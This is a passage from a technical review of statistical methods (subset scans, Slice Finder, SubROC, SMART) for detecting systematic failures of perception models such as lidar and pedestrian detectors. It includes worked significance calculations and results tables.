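Adee and colleagues report no significance test for these changes and no correction for the number of conditions tried. The algorithm accepts any fall in the count, however small. If a useless condition were equally likely to raise or lower the count, two or three of the five conditions added would be expected to pass by chance, and three passed. Only the experts' judgement of size and plausibility separates traffic density from driving context. The experts also chose the candidate conditions by looking at flagged scenes from the same dataset later used to test them.

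A shuffling test would be more informative here too. An analyst could randomly reassign the traffic-density labels to scenes, refill the tables, recount the flagged scenes, and repeat this a thousand times. If hardly any of the shuffles produced a fall as large as 24.5%, the traffic labels would contain information about misses. The number of table rows alone is unlikely to explain the fall, because vehicle activity also has four states and it raised the count by 29%. But comparing miss rates in dense and light traffic, at equal occlusion and distance, would answer the safety question more directly.

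Adee and colleagues defend the use of experts against the objection that software could learn a better network from the data alone. They argue that such software can use only the variables already labelled, whereas a person looking at a scene can notice cars on a trailer. This is a good argument for the review step, even if the rule that selects the scenes is poor. However, a new condition needs new labels before anyone can test it, and neither the trailers nor the construction sites had any. Adee and colleagues suggest automating part of the labelling and ranking the candidates by importance when resources are short.

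Adee also proposes checking the network periodically against new recordings from test fleets. This would suit the method better than a random split, because the tables would come from old data and the new recordings could contain kinds of scene that the old data lacked. The total score would then not be tied to 5%, and a clear rise above that level would be a sign that the network no longer described the roads where the vehicles drive.

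## Scanning every subset for an excess of rare results

Adee and colleagues took their ranges of p-values from Fast Generalized Subset Scan (McFowland and colleagues, 2013), but they used only the first half of the method and judged each scene separately. The full method searches for the group of objects with the greatest excess of low p-values, and the objects can come from anywhere in the data. It can then test whether chance would produce a group that extreme.

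Statisticians call this method a scan statistic. *Efficient Regression Models for Scan Statistics* (2026) describes the general approach as maximizing a test statistic over many candidate regions to detect local departures from an assumed background model.

McFowland and colleagues give the example of smuggling. One shipment of pineapples that weighs slightly too much means little, but a series of them from the same country may mean that someone has hollowed out the fruit and filled it with drugs. Similarly, a detector may miss one car on a trailer by chance, but 20 such misses would suggest a weakness.

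### Scoring a group

The data form a table with a row for each record (a container, a hospital visit or a car) and a column for each attribute. As in the lidar study, a Bayesian network gives each entry a likelihood, and ranking the likelihoods gives each entry a range of p-values. But McFowland and colleagues let software learn the network's arrows and smooth the probability tables. For an attribute with two values, they add 0.5 to each count. If a combination of conditions contains three training cars and the detector found all three, the estimated miss probability is 0.5/4, or 12.5%, instead of zero.

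A subset $S$ consists of some of the rows and some of the columns. Let $N(S)$ be its number of entries and $N_\alpha(S)$ the number that are significant at level $\alpha$. If the network is correct, $N_\alpha(S)$ should be about $\alpha N(S)$. The nonparametric scan statistic measures the excess at whichever level makes it most striking:

$$F(S) = \max_{\alpha \le \alpha_{\max}} \phi\big(\alpha, N_\alpha(S), N(S)\big).$$

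"Nonparametric" means the statistic assumes no particular distribution for the raw data. Varying $\alpha$ lets the statistic detect either a few very unusual entries or many slightly unusual ones. Adee and colleagues instead fixed $\alpha$ at 5%. McFowland and colleagues set $\alpha_{\max}$ to 0.1 in most of their experiments.

The function $\phi$ can take several forms. The Berk-Jones form is

$$\phi_{BJ} = N\,K\!\left(\frac{N_\alpha}{N}, \alpha\right), \qquad K(x,y) = x\ln\frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}.$$

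$K$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the observed share $x$ and the expected share $y$. Suppose 5 of 20 p-values are below 0.05. The divergence between 0.25 and 0.05 is 0.402 − 0.177 = 0.225, so the score is 20 × 0.225, or about 4.5. The score is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so 4.5 means that five significant values out of 20 are about 90 times more probable if the true share is 25% than if it is 5%. If 50 of 200 p-values were below 0.05, the share would be the same but the score would be ten times as large, about 45.

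McFowland and colleagues also tried the Higher Criticism form, which counts how many standard deviations $N_\alpha$ lies above its expected value. It gives more weight to single extreme entries than Berk-Jones does. Five significant values out of 20 score 4.1 under Higher Criticism and 4.5 under Berk-Jones, while a single entry with a p-value of 0.001 scores 31.6 under Higher Criticism and 6.9 under Berk-Jones.

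### Finding the best group without trying them all

Twenty cars form more than a million possible groups, and each additional car doubles the number. The search can find the best group without scoring them all. For a fixed $\alpha$ and fixed columns, each car contributes a fixed amount to $N_\alpha$. All groups of seven cars have the same $N$, and the score rises with $N_\alpha$, so the best group of seven consists of the seven cars that contribute most. The search therefore sorts the cars by contribution and scores the top one, the top two, and so on, which takes 20 calculations for each $\alpha$.

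The same shortcut works for columns when the rows are fixed. The full search starts with a random set of columns, finds the best rows for them, then the best columns for those rows, and repeats until nothing changes. This can end at a local optimum, so McFowland and colleagues restart the search 50 times.

An unrestricted search may group records that have nothing in common. McFowland and colleagues therefore limit each search to a neighbourhood of one central record and all records that differ from it in at most a set number of attributes, usually one. In tests on 100 datasets small enough to check, this restricted search always found the true maximum.

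In driving data, a neighbourhood would contain cars that share all but one of their recorded conditions with a central car. A slice is usually much broader. In *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, McFowland, Somanchi and Neill (2018) developed a version that searches groups more like slices. It looks through subpopulations defined by attribute values for the one that a treatment affects most. They prove that, under certain conditions, the method controls both false alarms and missed effects in large samples, and they claim these are the first such guarantees for subset scanning.

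### Testing the maximum

A high score is much weaker evidence when a search has picked the group. Suppose again that five of 20 cars are significant at the 5% level, considering only whether the detector found each car. All 20 together score 4.5, but the search can drop the 15 cars that aren't significant, and the remaining five score 5 × ln 20, or 15.0.

If the network is correct and the cars are independent, a fixed group of 20 reaches 4.5 at the 5% level only when at least five cars are significant, which has a probability of 0.26%. A search over subsets of the 20 needs only two significant cars, because that pair alone scores 6.0. The probability of at least two significant cars is 26%. If the search can also choose any $\alpha$ up to 0.1, the probability of reaching 4.5 rises to about 64%.

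Bonferroni's rule would be a poor remedy, since it would divide the threshold by a million even though most of the groups overlap heavily. McFowland and colleagues propose randomisation testing instead. The analyst creates many replica datasets in which the null hypothesis holds, each as large as the test set, either by drawing records at random from the training data or by generating them from the network. The analyst then runs the whole search on each replica and keeps its highest score. If $T_{\text{beat}}$ of the $T$ replicas score higher than the real subset, its p-value is

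$$p = \frac{T_{\text{beat}} + 1}{T + 1}.$$

If nine of 999 replicas score higher, the p-value is 0.01. Because every replica goes through the same search, the comparison accounts for all the subsets the search could have chosen and their overlap. If there is nothing to find, the probability of reporting any subset is at most the chosen significance level.

A significant maximum score doesn't show that every member of the group is affected, because the search also picks up cars that are unusual by chance. To look for further groups, the analyst can remove the highest-scoring one and search again with the same threshold. According to *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs*, this is a cautious test for the later groups.

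### Experiments with containers, hospitals and networks

McFowland and colleagues did not use randomisation testing in their own experiments, because they could compare contaminated datasets directly with clean ones. They measured how well each method separated anomalous records from normal ones (the area under the precision-recall curve) and contaminated datasets from clean ones (the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 50%).

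The customs data listed 10 attributes, such as country of origin, commodity and weight, for containers shipped from Asia to the United States. The data had no known cases of smuggling, so McFowland and colleagues copied a random record several times and redrew one or two attributes in each copy. They ran 10 such designs, each with 50 contaminated and 50 clean datasets.

The disease-surveillance test used 2004 emergency-department visits from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with simulated cases from an anthrax release added. The methods were trained on 90 days of visits and had to detect the outbreak within its first two days.

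The table compares both forms of the scan with three older methods. One grows groups step by step, one tests rules that combine up to two attribute values, and one ranks single records by likelihood. The customs results are for designs with one altered attribute.

| Data | What the method must separate | Scan, Berk-Jones | Scan, Higher Criticism | Stepwise groups | Rules | Single records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
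| Customs, 10 anomalies in 1,000 | Records | 76.9% | 52.3% | 62.2% | 47.7% | 18.8% |
| Customs, 10 anomalies in 1,000 | Datasets | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.6% | 77.2% | 66.6% |
| Customs, 100 anomalies in 10,000 | Records | 79.7% | 40.2% | not completed | 41.8% | 8.0% |
| Customs, 100 anomalies in 10,000 | Datasets | 99.9% | 97.4% | not completed | 99.3% | 78.6% |
| Hospital visits | Records | 63.8% | 49.7% | 74.3% | 51.5% | 47.6% |
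| Hospital visits | Datasets | 95.4% | 89.1% | 93.2% | 91.6% | 84.8% |

The Berk-Jones scan was best at finding the anomalous containers in nine of the 10 customs designs. But the artificial groups suited it, because their members were near-copies of each other and the scan searches for near-copies. In the more realistic anthrax test, the stepwise method was better at identifying the affected patients. The scan scored higher at detecting that there was an outbreak, 95.4% against 93.2%, but the difference is within the margin of error. The stepwise method was far slower, taking about a week for each customs dataset of 10,000 records.

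The third test used seven types of attack on a simulated military computer network. When attacks made up 1% of the records, Higher Criticism tended to find them best. When they made up 10%, the Berk-Jones scan and the stepwise method separated attacked from normal datasets almost perfectly. But the scan did poorly on two types of attack until McFowland and colleagues changed its neighbourhood size and $\alpha_{\max}$. They acknowledge that an analyst would not usually know the right settings in advance.

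### Why large groups win

Randomisation testing controls false alarms, but the search can still return the wrong group. Chunpai Wang, Daniel Neill and Feng Chen examine this problem in the calibrated-scan paper, using networks in which a group must be connected. A search can assemble a large group with a high share of significant members by chance alone, especially at a lenient $\alpha$. The statistic compares that share with $\alpha$, which is the expected share for a random group but far too low for the best group found by searching many.

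In one of their examples, a network of 7,066 Wikipedia users contains an affected group of 100, and 75% of the group's p-values are significant at the 1% level. This group has a Berk-Jones score of about 289. But the search ranks a group of 900 users higher, with a score of about 1,100, because 74.4% of its p-values are significant at the 9% level. Only 8% of these 900 users belong to the affected group.

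Wang, Neill and Chen replace $\alpha$ in the score with the expected share for the best group of the same size,

$$\alpha'(N,\alpha) = \frac{1}{N}\,E\Big[\max_{|S|=N} N_\alpha(S)\Big],$$

which they estimate from 200 simulated datasets. The best group of 900 users would have 69.9% significant values by chance, so the large group's score falls from 1,100 to about 4.5. The calibrated search instead returns a group of 202 users with a score of 62. The paper reports that 72% of this group was truly affected, which can't be right if only 100 users were affected, but the group is clearly much closer to the target.

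Across five networks and five signal strengths, the calibrated scan had an average F-score of 0.603. The F-score combines the share of the reported group that is truly affected with the share of the affected group that the method finds. The best competing method scored 0.451 and was too slow to run on two of the networks. When Wang, Neill and Chen removed the calibration but kept the same search, the average F-score fell below that of every competitor but one.

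They also derived formulas that give a lower bound for $\alpha'$ without simulation. The formulas were 400 to 2,200 times faster but less accurate when the signal was weak. Calibration makes groups of different sizes comparable, but the final randomisation test is still needed because the search picks the best size and the best $\alpha$.

### When the data are correlated

The simulations in the 2022 paper draw each p-value independently. If real p-values tend to be low together, as they may for cars in the same rainstorm, the real maximum will often exceed the simulated ones even when nothing is wrong.

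Herlands, McFowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Subset Scanning for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Non-iid Data*, had already developed a scan for correlated measurements. They model the normal data as a Gaussian process, in which every set of measurements follows a joint normal distribution and measurements close together in space or time tend to be similar. The model supplies a list of expected values $\mu$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ of the covariances between points. The alternative hypothesis is that all points in the subset have shifted by the same amount. If $w$ is a list with a one for each point in the subset and a zero for every other point, the score at the best-fitting shift is

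$$\frac{\big(w^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)\big)^2}{2\,w^{T}\Sigma^{-1}w}.$$

Suppose 10 measurements all lie one standard deviation above expectation. The group scores 5 if they are independent, but 0.9 if each pair has a correlation of 0.5, because one shared disturbance could then have raised them all.

Correlation also breaks the ordering property, since how much a point adds to the score depends on the other points in the group. Herlands and colleagues therefore use approximate searches within neighbourhoods. For the randomisation test, they draw replicas from the fitted Gaussian process, so that the replicas have the same correlations as the model.

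In simulations on a grid of 400 points, the Gaussian-process scans found the altered points more accurately than the competing methods over nearly the whole range of signal strengths. Their advantage was smaller on real data, which consisted of calls to New York's city-services line during a month when residents of upper Manhattan reported brown tap water. The group they found contained 7.22 water-related calls for each unrelated call, compared with 0.07 in the data as a whole. A subset scan that assumed independence reached 7.06, while methods that judged points one by one reached at most 0.44. In this case, searching for groups improved the results much more than modelling the correlation did.

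### Scans of image networks

Later researchers applied the scan to neural networks that process or produce images. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021) applies it to a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. The rows of the table are images and the columns are nodes in one layer of the network. Each entry's p-value is the share of real background images that activate the node at least as strongly as the test image does. The scan looks for a group of images and a group of nodes that together have an excess of low p-values, which would suggest that the images are generated.

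*Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning* (2022) applies the same procedure to a generative model to compare normal, non-creative and creative outputs.

Neither application concerns missed objects. A similar scan of a camera-based detector's activations could pick out unusual recordings before anyone had labelled them, which would be useful when labels are scarce. But unusual activations are not errors, and an engineer can't tell from a list of nodes whether the trouble is glare or fog. Someone would still have to look at the images and then measure the miss rate.

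### A calibrated scan of the lidar data

McFowland and colleagues describe a subset with more significant entries than expected as only "potentially" affected, but Adee and colleagues used that criterion as their rule for flagging scenes. Randomisation testing would supply the threshold that this rule lacks. It would be easy to add because scenes are fixed groups, so the analyst only has to score each one and keep the maximum.

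Limiting false alarms across the whole test set would require a much stricter threshold. In a test set of 1,900 scenes with 10 independent cars each, the original rule flags a scene with one significant car, which has a Berk-Jones score of 0.2. For a 5% chance of any false alarm across all the scenes, a scene would need six significant cars and a score of 11.4. Many scenes worth reviewing would fall short. A sensible compromise would be to give the experts the highest-scoring scenes in order and claim significance only for those above the threshold.

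A full subset scan would be more useful than the scene rule because it could combine similar cars from different scenes. If the detector missed one visible car in each of 30 drives under the same unusual mix of recorded conditions, the scan could report the misses as one group, whereas the scene rule would count them as 30 separate events. But the scan would still search for surprising outcomes rather than high miss rates, as the scene rule does.

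Computing time rises in proportion to the number of replicas, so 999 replicas take about 1,000 times as long as one search. The added time is negligible for fixed scenes but could be long for a search over subsets of 200,000 cars, although the replicas can run in parallel.

The assumptions about the null model are harder to meet. Making replicas by drawing single cars at random would ignore the weather and traffic that cars in a scene share, so real scenes would look too extreme. Drawing whole scenes, or preferably whole drives, would preserve this dependence, but it requires enough separate drives to draw from. Herlands and colleagues' model can't be substituted directly because it describes numerical measurements with normally distributed noise, while a detection is a yes-or-no outcome.

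Replicas generated from the experts' network would also lack whatever the network leaves out. It leaves out distance, so a real cluster of misses among distant cars could easily score higher than every simulated maximum without revealing anything new.

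## Searching recorded attributes for weak slices

Slice Finder, SubROC and SMART look for high error directly, unlike the scene rule and the subset scan. All three search a table that already lists attributes for every example. Their developers tested them on tabular data such as census returns, bank records and patient files, not on camera images or lidar scans.

### The table a perception team would need

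For missed objects, the table would have a row for each real object, a column for whether the detector missed it, and a column for each recorded condition. It is easy to compute distance and size from the labelled box, and the sun's height from the time and the vehicle's position. For occlusion, glare and spray, a person usually has to look at the recording, or a second model has to label it, in which case that model's mistakes enter the table.

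None of these methods can directly identify a condition that isn't recorded as an attribute. The cars on trailers that the Bosch experts noticed, for example, would show up indirectly at best, perhaps as cars unusually high above the road.

Zhao, Tang and colleagues note in their university course slides, *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics* (2022), that Slice Finder can handle unstructured data if annotations replace columns. Rauba and colleagues, who developed SMART, are more cautious about images, pointing out that an image is a grid of pixel intensities without named features. To work on images, SMART would need descriptive data that often doesn't exist and a new way of turning a hypothesis into a slice. Driving data have an advantage over most image collections because the vehicle's logs and the box labels already supply some attributes.

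### From single attributes to combinations

Slice Finder is the oldest of the three. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduces it with a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. The model's error measure is log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. Answering 50% every time scores 0.693. The average loss over 30,000 people is 0.35, but it is 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for the 400 people with a doctorate.

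Slice Finder starts with slices defined by one attribute, such as night, rain or bicycles in driving data. Numerical attributes such as distance must first be divided into ranges. Slice Finder compares each slice with the rest of the data and reports it if the difference is large and statistically significant. It then adds a second attribute to the slices it did not report, producing combinations such as bicycles at night. The search ends when it has found the number of slices the user asked for or when no candidates are left.

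Slice Finder never subdivides a slice that it has reported. This keeps the results short and readable, but in safety work it can hide the narrower condition behind the failures. If a detector does badly in rain only because it does very badly in rain at night, the search reports rain rather than rain at night.

Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which splits the data into slices that don't overlap. Its five best census slices included one with seven people and one with five. The attribute search returned five slices, each defined by one attribute, ranging from 14,065 married people to 67 people with one particular capital gain.

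Every slice has to pass two checks. The first is a minimum effect size,

$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\bar{\ell}_S-\bar{\ell}_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_R^2}},$$

where $\bar{\ell}_S$ and $\bar{\ell}_R$ are the average losses in the slice and in the rest of the data, and $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_R^2$ are the variances of the individual losses. A value of 1 means that the two averages lie one standard deviation apart. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The user chooses the minimum, and Chung and colleagues set it to 0.4 in several experiments.

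The second check is Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to differ in size and variance:

$$t = \frac{\bar{\ell}_S-\bar{\ell}_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2/n_S+\sigma_R^2/n_R}}.$$

Here $n_S$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of examples. Collecting more data of the same kind raises $t$ but barely changes $\phi$.

Neither formula suits missed objects very well. In the earlier low-sun example, the miss rate rose from 5% to 15%, but the effect size is only 0.34 because a miss is a yes-or-no outcome with a large variance. A minimum effect size of 0.4 would therefore discard a condition that triples the miss rate. For 6 misses in 40 objects, Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.04, whereas the binomial calculation gave 0.014. For misses, it makes more sense to set the minimum in percentage points and keep the binomial test.

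To test the search, Chung and colleagues planted weak slices by flipping labels at random in slices they had chosen. The attribute search recovered these slices more accurately than the decision tree, and both did far better than a method that groups similar examples. Even on 1/128 of the census data, or about 230 people, the attribute search found mostly the same slices as on the full data, with a relative accuracy of 0.88. All of these experiments assumed that every slice was statistically significant, so they don't measure how often the method raises false alarms.

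### An error budget that grows with each discovery

Bonferroni's rule requires knowing the number of tests in advance, but Slice Finder's users may stop after five slices or ask for fifty more. Chung and colleagues therefore use alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008. The analyst starts with a budget of allowed error, called wealth, and stakes some of it on each test. The analyst keeps the stake and gains a bonus if the test rejects the null hypothesis, and loses the stake otherwise. In the standard version, a stake of $c$ allows a test at significance level $c/(1+c)$, and the starting wealth and the bonus can both be 0.05.

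Suppose an analyst tests four conditions and always stakes half of the current wealth. The table shows the same four p-values tested in two orders.

| Order | Condition | p-value | Level of the test | Significant? | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare first | Glare | 0.001 | 0.024 | Yes | 0.100 |
| | Rain | 0.03 | 0.048 | Yes | 0.150 |
| | Tunnels | 0.40 | 0.070 | No | 0.075 |
| | Bridges | 0.60 | 0.036 | No | 0.038 |
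| Bridges first | Bridges | 0.60 | 0.024 | No | 0.025 |
| | Tunnels | 0.40 | 0.012 | No | 0.013 |
| | Rain | 0.03 | 0.006 | No | 0.006 |
| | Glare | 0.001 | 0.003 | Yes | 0.056 |

The first order yields two discoveries and the second yields one. Bonferroni's rule and the Benjamini-Hochberg rule would both find only glare, whatever the order.

Slice Finder uses a riskier policy, called best-foot-forward, which stakes all of its wealth on every test. Under the standard rule, this policy also finds glare and rain in the first order, then loses all its wealth on tunnels. In the second order, it loses all its wealth on bridges and finds nothing.

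The analyst must choose the order of the tests without looking at the p-values, and a good order puts the most likely weaknesses first. Slice Finder starts with slices that have few attributes and many examples, since these tend to give significant results. In driving data, this would put night and rain early and rare conditions late, when one non-significant result may already have used up the budget. Engineers searching for rare conditions could instead rank the candidate slices by how strongly they suspect the model fails on them.

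Chung and colleagues describe the guarantee as $E(V)/E(R) \le \alpha$, where $V$ is the number of false discoveries and $R$ is the total number of discoveries. This can't hold when no slice is weak, because every discovery is then false and the ratio is 1. Foster and Stine's result adds a constant to the denominator. With a starting wealth of 0.05, it is $E(V)/(E(R)+1) \le 0.05$.

A more practical problem is that the effect-size check comes first and uses the same data. Only the slices that pass it count as tests and put wealth at risk. Suppose a large dataset contains 1,000 harmless slices of 20 examples each, and losses vary about equally inside and outside the slices. Chance alone will give about 45 of them an effect size of 0.4 or more. In a slice of 20, an effect that large implies a p-value of about 0.045 or less, which is below the first test's level of 0.048. Each success makes the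 next test easier to pass, so all 45 would pass. With 100 examples per slice, the effect-size check lets through fewer than one harmless slice in 10,000, so a minimum slice size would prevent most of these false positives.

Chung and colleagues compared the correction rules on the census data and found that alpha-investing produced slightly more accurate slices than Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because they call Bonferroni's rule conservative but also say it has a high false-discovery rate.

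### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

When a slice stands out in a search, its high error rate is usually due in part to chance. In the earlier example of 200 harmless conditions, the worst one will have six or seven misses in 40 objects on average, a rate of about 16%. In fresh recordings, the same condition would average two misses in 40 objects.

Real weaknesses also look worse than they are. If Bonferroni's rule requires at least nine misses in 40, a condition with a true miss rate of 15% appears in the results only when its observed rate is at least 22.5%.

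The remedy is a holdout, which is data kept out of the search and used only to test the slices it finds. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) uses one. The method is designed for models that sort examples into two classes by giving each a score, such as the probability that a patient is ill. Its main error measure is the ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The search ranks slices by how far their AUC falls below that of the whole dataset, and can give extra weight to slices that are large or that contain both classes in similar numbers.

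SubROC searches all combinations of attributes up to a chosen length. For each slice, it computes a limit on how badly the model could perform on any subdivision and skips the subdivisions if that limit is too low to matter. On one credit dataset with one error measure, skipping them cut the search time from about 1.25 hours to less than 10 seconds.

SubROC takes each slice found in the search half and computes its AUC in the other half. It then draws 1,000 random subsets from that other half, each with the same number of examples of each class as the slice. The p-value is the share of random subsets that do at least as badly as the slice. The subsets must match the slice in size because small groups vary more by chance, and in class balance because it can affect the error measure. SubROC then applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli rule, which allows for overlapping slices.

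Siegl and colleagues compared this procedure with a basic search for the lowest AUC that ignores slice size and class balance. They split each dataset into four equal parts for training the model, searching, testing and evaluation. "AUC shortfall" in the table is the average gap in AUC between the top five slices and the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Examples | Basic: average slice size | Basic: AUC shortfall | Basic: significant | Full: average slice size | Full: AUC shortfall | Full: significant |
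|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 199,523 | 25 | 0.95 | 1 of 5 | 6,753 | 0.05 | 99 of 100 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 27 | 0.92 | 0 of 5 | 6,492 | 0.06 | 77 of 100 |
| Bank | 45,211 | 22 | 0.83 | 0 of 5 | 311 | 0.16 | 22 of 100 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 24 | 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 1,506 | 0.12 | 38 of 100 |
| Approval | 690 | 29 | 0.64 | 0 of 5 | none | none | 0 of 41 |

The basic search found slices where the model appeared to perform extremely badly, but only one of the 25 was statistically significant. In the Census data, its top slices had about 25 people each, with only about one from the smaller class, so a single badly scored person could push the AUC close to zero. The full method found much larger slices where the model performed modestly worse, and most of these were significant when the dataset was large.

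In a further test on the Adult data, Siegl and colleagues reversed the model's ranking for a slice of 54 people, about 0.4% of the search data, which lowered the slice's AUC from 0.90 to 0.1. The full method put closely matching slices at the top of its list, while the basic search missed them. Searches with two other error measures also missed the planted slice, even though the failure was extreme.

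The number of random subsets can also determine whether a slice passes. With 1,000 subsets, p-values come in steps of 0.001, and a slice that does worse than every random subset gets a p-value of exactly zero, because SubROC leaves out the added one in McFowland and colleagues' formula. For 100 slices, the Benjamini-Yekutieli limits for the two smallest p-values are about 0.0001 and 0.0002. In the Bank data, two of 100 slices passed when the search used another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, so both p-values must have been zero. With the added one, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, and at least 11 slices would have to reach it before any could pass. Drawing 100,000 subsets instead of 1,000 would allow a single slice to pass even with the added one.

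Objects that a detector misses have no score, so AUC can't be computed for them. A perception team would compare miss rates instead, and could match the random subsets on distance rather than on class. A night slice full of faraway cars would then be compared with random groups of cars at the same distances, so distance alone could not explain a significant result. As with the Bosch data, each drive should go entirely into one half of the data or the other.

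### The price of a holdout

In SubROC's experiments, the test discarded almost every slice when the search part had fewer than 2,500 examples. A team studying rare driving conditions can easily have fewer than that.

In the low-sun example, a corrected test of all 200 conditions on all the data has a 14% chance of detecting a true miss rate of 15%. Splitting the data leaves 20 low-sun objects in each half instead of 40. If the analyst picks the 10 worst conditions in the first half and tests them in the second at a threshold of 0.05/10, low sun will be among the 10 about half the time. When it is, the second test has a 17% chance of detecting it, so the overall chance of detection is about 8%.

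For a fixed list of conditions, then, splitting the data can be the worse choice. A holdout is worth the smaller test sample when nobody knows how many slices the search considered, for example because engineers browsed through the errors first. The test remains valid whatever happened in the search half. The holdout also gives unbiased miss rates for the 10 conditions, provided the analyst reports all of them, because reporting only the ones that pass would exaggerate the rates again.

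Randomisation testing of the entire search, as in the subset scan, avoids the split and uses all the data, but it requires a believable way to generate data without weak slices.

### A short list from a language model

Rauba and colleagues advise testing fewer slices, and the low-sun example shows how much this could help. With 10 hypotheses instead of 200, the Bonferroni threshold rises from 0.00025 to 0.005, so seven misses in 40 are enough to flag the low-sun slice, instead of nine. The chance of detecting it rises from 14% to 39%.

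Their method, SMART, has a language model write the list. The language model receives a description of the task, the names and typical values of the columns, and a summary of where the tested model was right and wrong on its training data. It then proposes hypotheses with a reason for each, and SMART turns each hypothesis into a rule that selects a slice. In the final step, which Rauba and colleagues call self-falsification, SMART tests each slice on data and drops the hypotheses that the data don't support.

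On one healthcare dataset, the language model generated the hypotheses that predictions would be worse for elderly patients, for patients with several illnesses and for patients whose doctors had chosen to wait rather than treat. Accuracy differed significantly from the average for patients aged 72 or over (by 19 percentage points) and for the untreated group (by 20 points). For patients with several illnesses, it differed by less than three points (p = 0.90).

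Most of the experiments used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Rauba and colleagues compared SMART with Slice Finder and with SliceLine, DivExplorer and Autostrat, which also search combinations of attributes. In one experiment, they took each method's top slice from a set of prostate-cancer patients and measured, on new patients, how much the model's accuracy in that slice differed from its accuracy elsewhere. They used several models, including logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. In another experiment, they simulated data on reoffending, damaged the predictions for one, two or three of five groups, and counted how often each method missed a damaged group.

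| Method | Accuracy gap, logistic regression | Accuracy gap, XGBoost | Overlooked, one group damaged | Overlooked, two groups | Overlooked, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0% | 5% | 38% |
| SMART without the data test | 0.17 | 0.09 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| SliceLine | 0.26 | 0.18 | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Autostrat | 0.24 | 0.09 | 75% | 88% | 92% |
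| DivExplorer | 0.05 | 0.14 | 5% | 40% | 72% |
| Slice Finder | 0.01 | 0.00 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

SMART did best throughout, but the comparison somewhat favored it. Slice Finder ranks large slices first, so its top slice was unlikely to have the widest gap. The five groups in the simulation were based on gender, race, age, income and education, which are the attributes a language model would suggest for data on reoffending.

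Rauba and colleagues also counted how many of each method's top 10 slices differed significantly from the average on new British patients. SMART averaged 9.45 and Slice Finder 3.85. Autostrat averaged 1, but it returned only one slice.

In simulated loan data where no attribute, such as annual rainfall, was related to default, SMART reported no weak slices in any of three set-ups. Slice Finder, DivExplorer and two versions of another search program each reported 20, the most that the experiment allowed. Besides testing fewer slices, SMART has the advantage here of first asking the language model whether the attributes could plausibly matter, and it can stop before testing any slices. Stopping there prevents false alarms, but it would also cause SMART to miss a real weak slice if rainfall did matter for a reason that the language model failed to identify.

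SMART can also run many more tests than its short list of hypotheses suggests. The standard version chooses the cutoff for a numerical attribute by trying many and keeping the one with the largest accuracy gap in the training data. A single hypothesis about distant objects could thus involve fifty tests, one for each cutoff tried. If the analyst then computes the p-value from the same data, correcting for the number of hypotheses is not enough. The accuracy gaps in the table avoid this problem because Rauba and colleagues measured them on new data.

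### Failures that nobody expects

A short list leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. For example, a language model asked about a lidar detector will surely propose rain, fog and distance, but it might not propose cars on trailers.

Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee SMART is free from bias, but they offer two safeguards. The language model works from a summary of the actual errors as well as from general knowledge, and SMART's report gives the reason for each test, so an expert can see what is missing and add it. To check whether the language model's prejudices could distort the results, they damaged predictions for either white or black people in simulated data. When they damaged 1% of a group's predictions, SMART ranked that group first in 78% of runs, whichever group it was. When they damaged 10%, it did so in at least 98% of runs.

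This is good evidence that data can correct a wrong expectation about a group already on the list, but it doesn't help with groups missing from the list. The expert's review might catch those, though it relies on the same kind of foresight that the Bosch study tried to go beyond by showing experts actual scenes.

In the low-sun example, testing a list of 10 conditions has a 39% chance of detecting the weakness if the list includes low sun, while testing all 200 conditions has a 14% chance. The short list is therefore better if it has more than about a one-in-three chance of including low sun. That seems likely for low sun, but much less likely for a condition that would surprise an engineer. SMART also depends on informative column names. When Rauba and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "feature_4", SMART found slices with smaller accuracy gaps.

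An analyst can combine the two approaches by splitting the 5% error budget, with 4% for the short list of 10 suspected conditions and 1% for the full search of all 200. Each suspected condition would have a threshold of 0.004, which still requires seven misses in 40, so the chance of detecting low sun from the short list would stay at 39%. In the full search, the threshold would fall to 0.00005, and a condition would need 10 misses instead of nine. The chance of finding a weakness that nobody suspected, already low with only 40 objects per condition, would drop from 14% to 7%.

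## Pedestrian detectors and predefined driving conditions

Slice Finder, SubROC and SMART need a table of attributes, which camera images rarely come with. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses an image model to fill in the table. An engineer first chooses attributes from the operational design domain, such as a pedestrian's age, clothing and visibility. The search then considers only those attributes and their combinations.

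They fix the list in advance because each weak slice then comes with a description that safety experts already use, and developers can tell from it which additional training images to collect.

### Labels from an image model

The labeller is CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet to give a picture and its caption similar numerical codes. To label a pedestrian's age, the software cuts the pedestrian out of the image and compares the cut-out with captions such as "a photo of a young person" and "a photo of an old person". The caption with the most similar code supplies the label.

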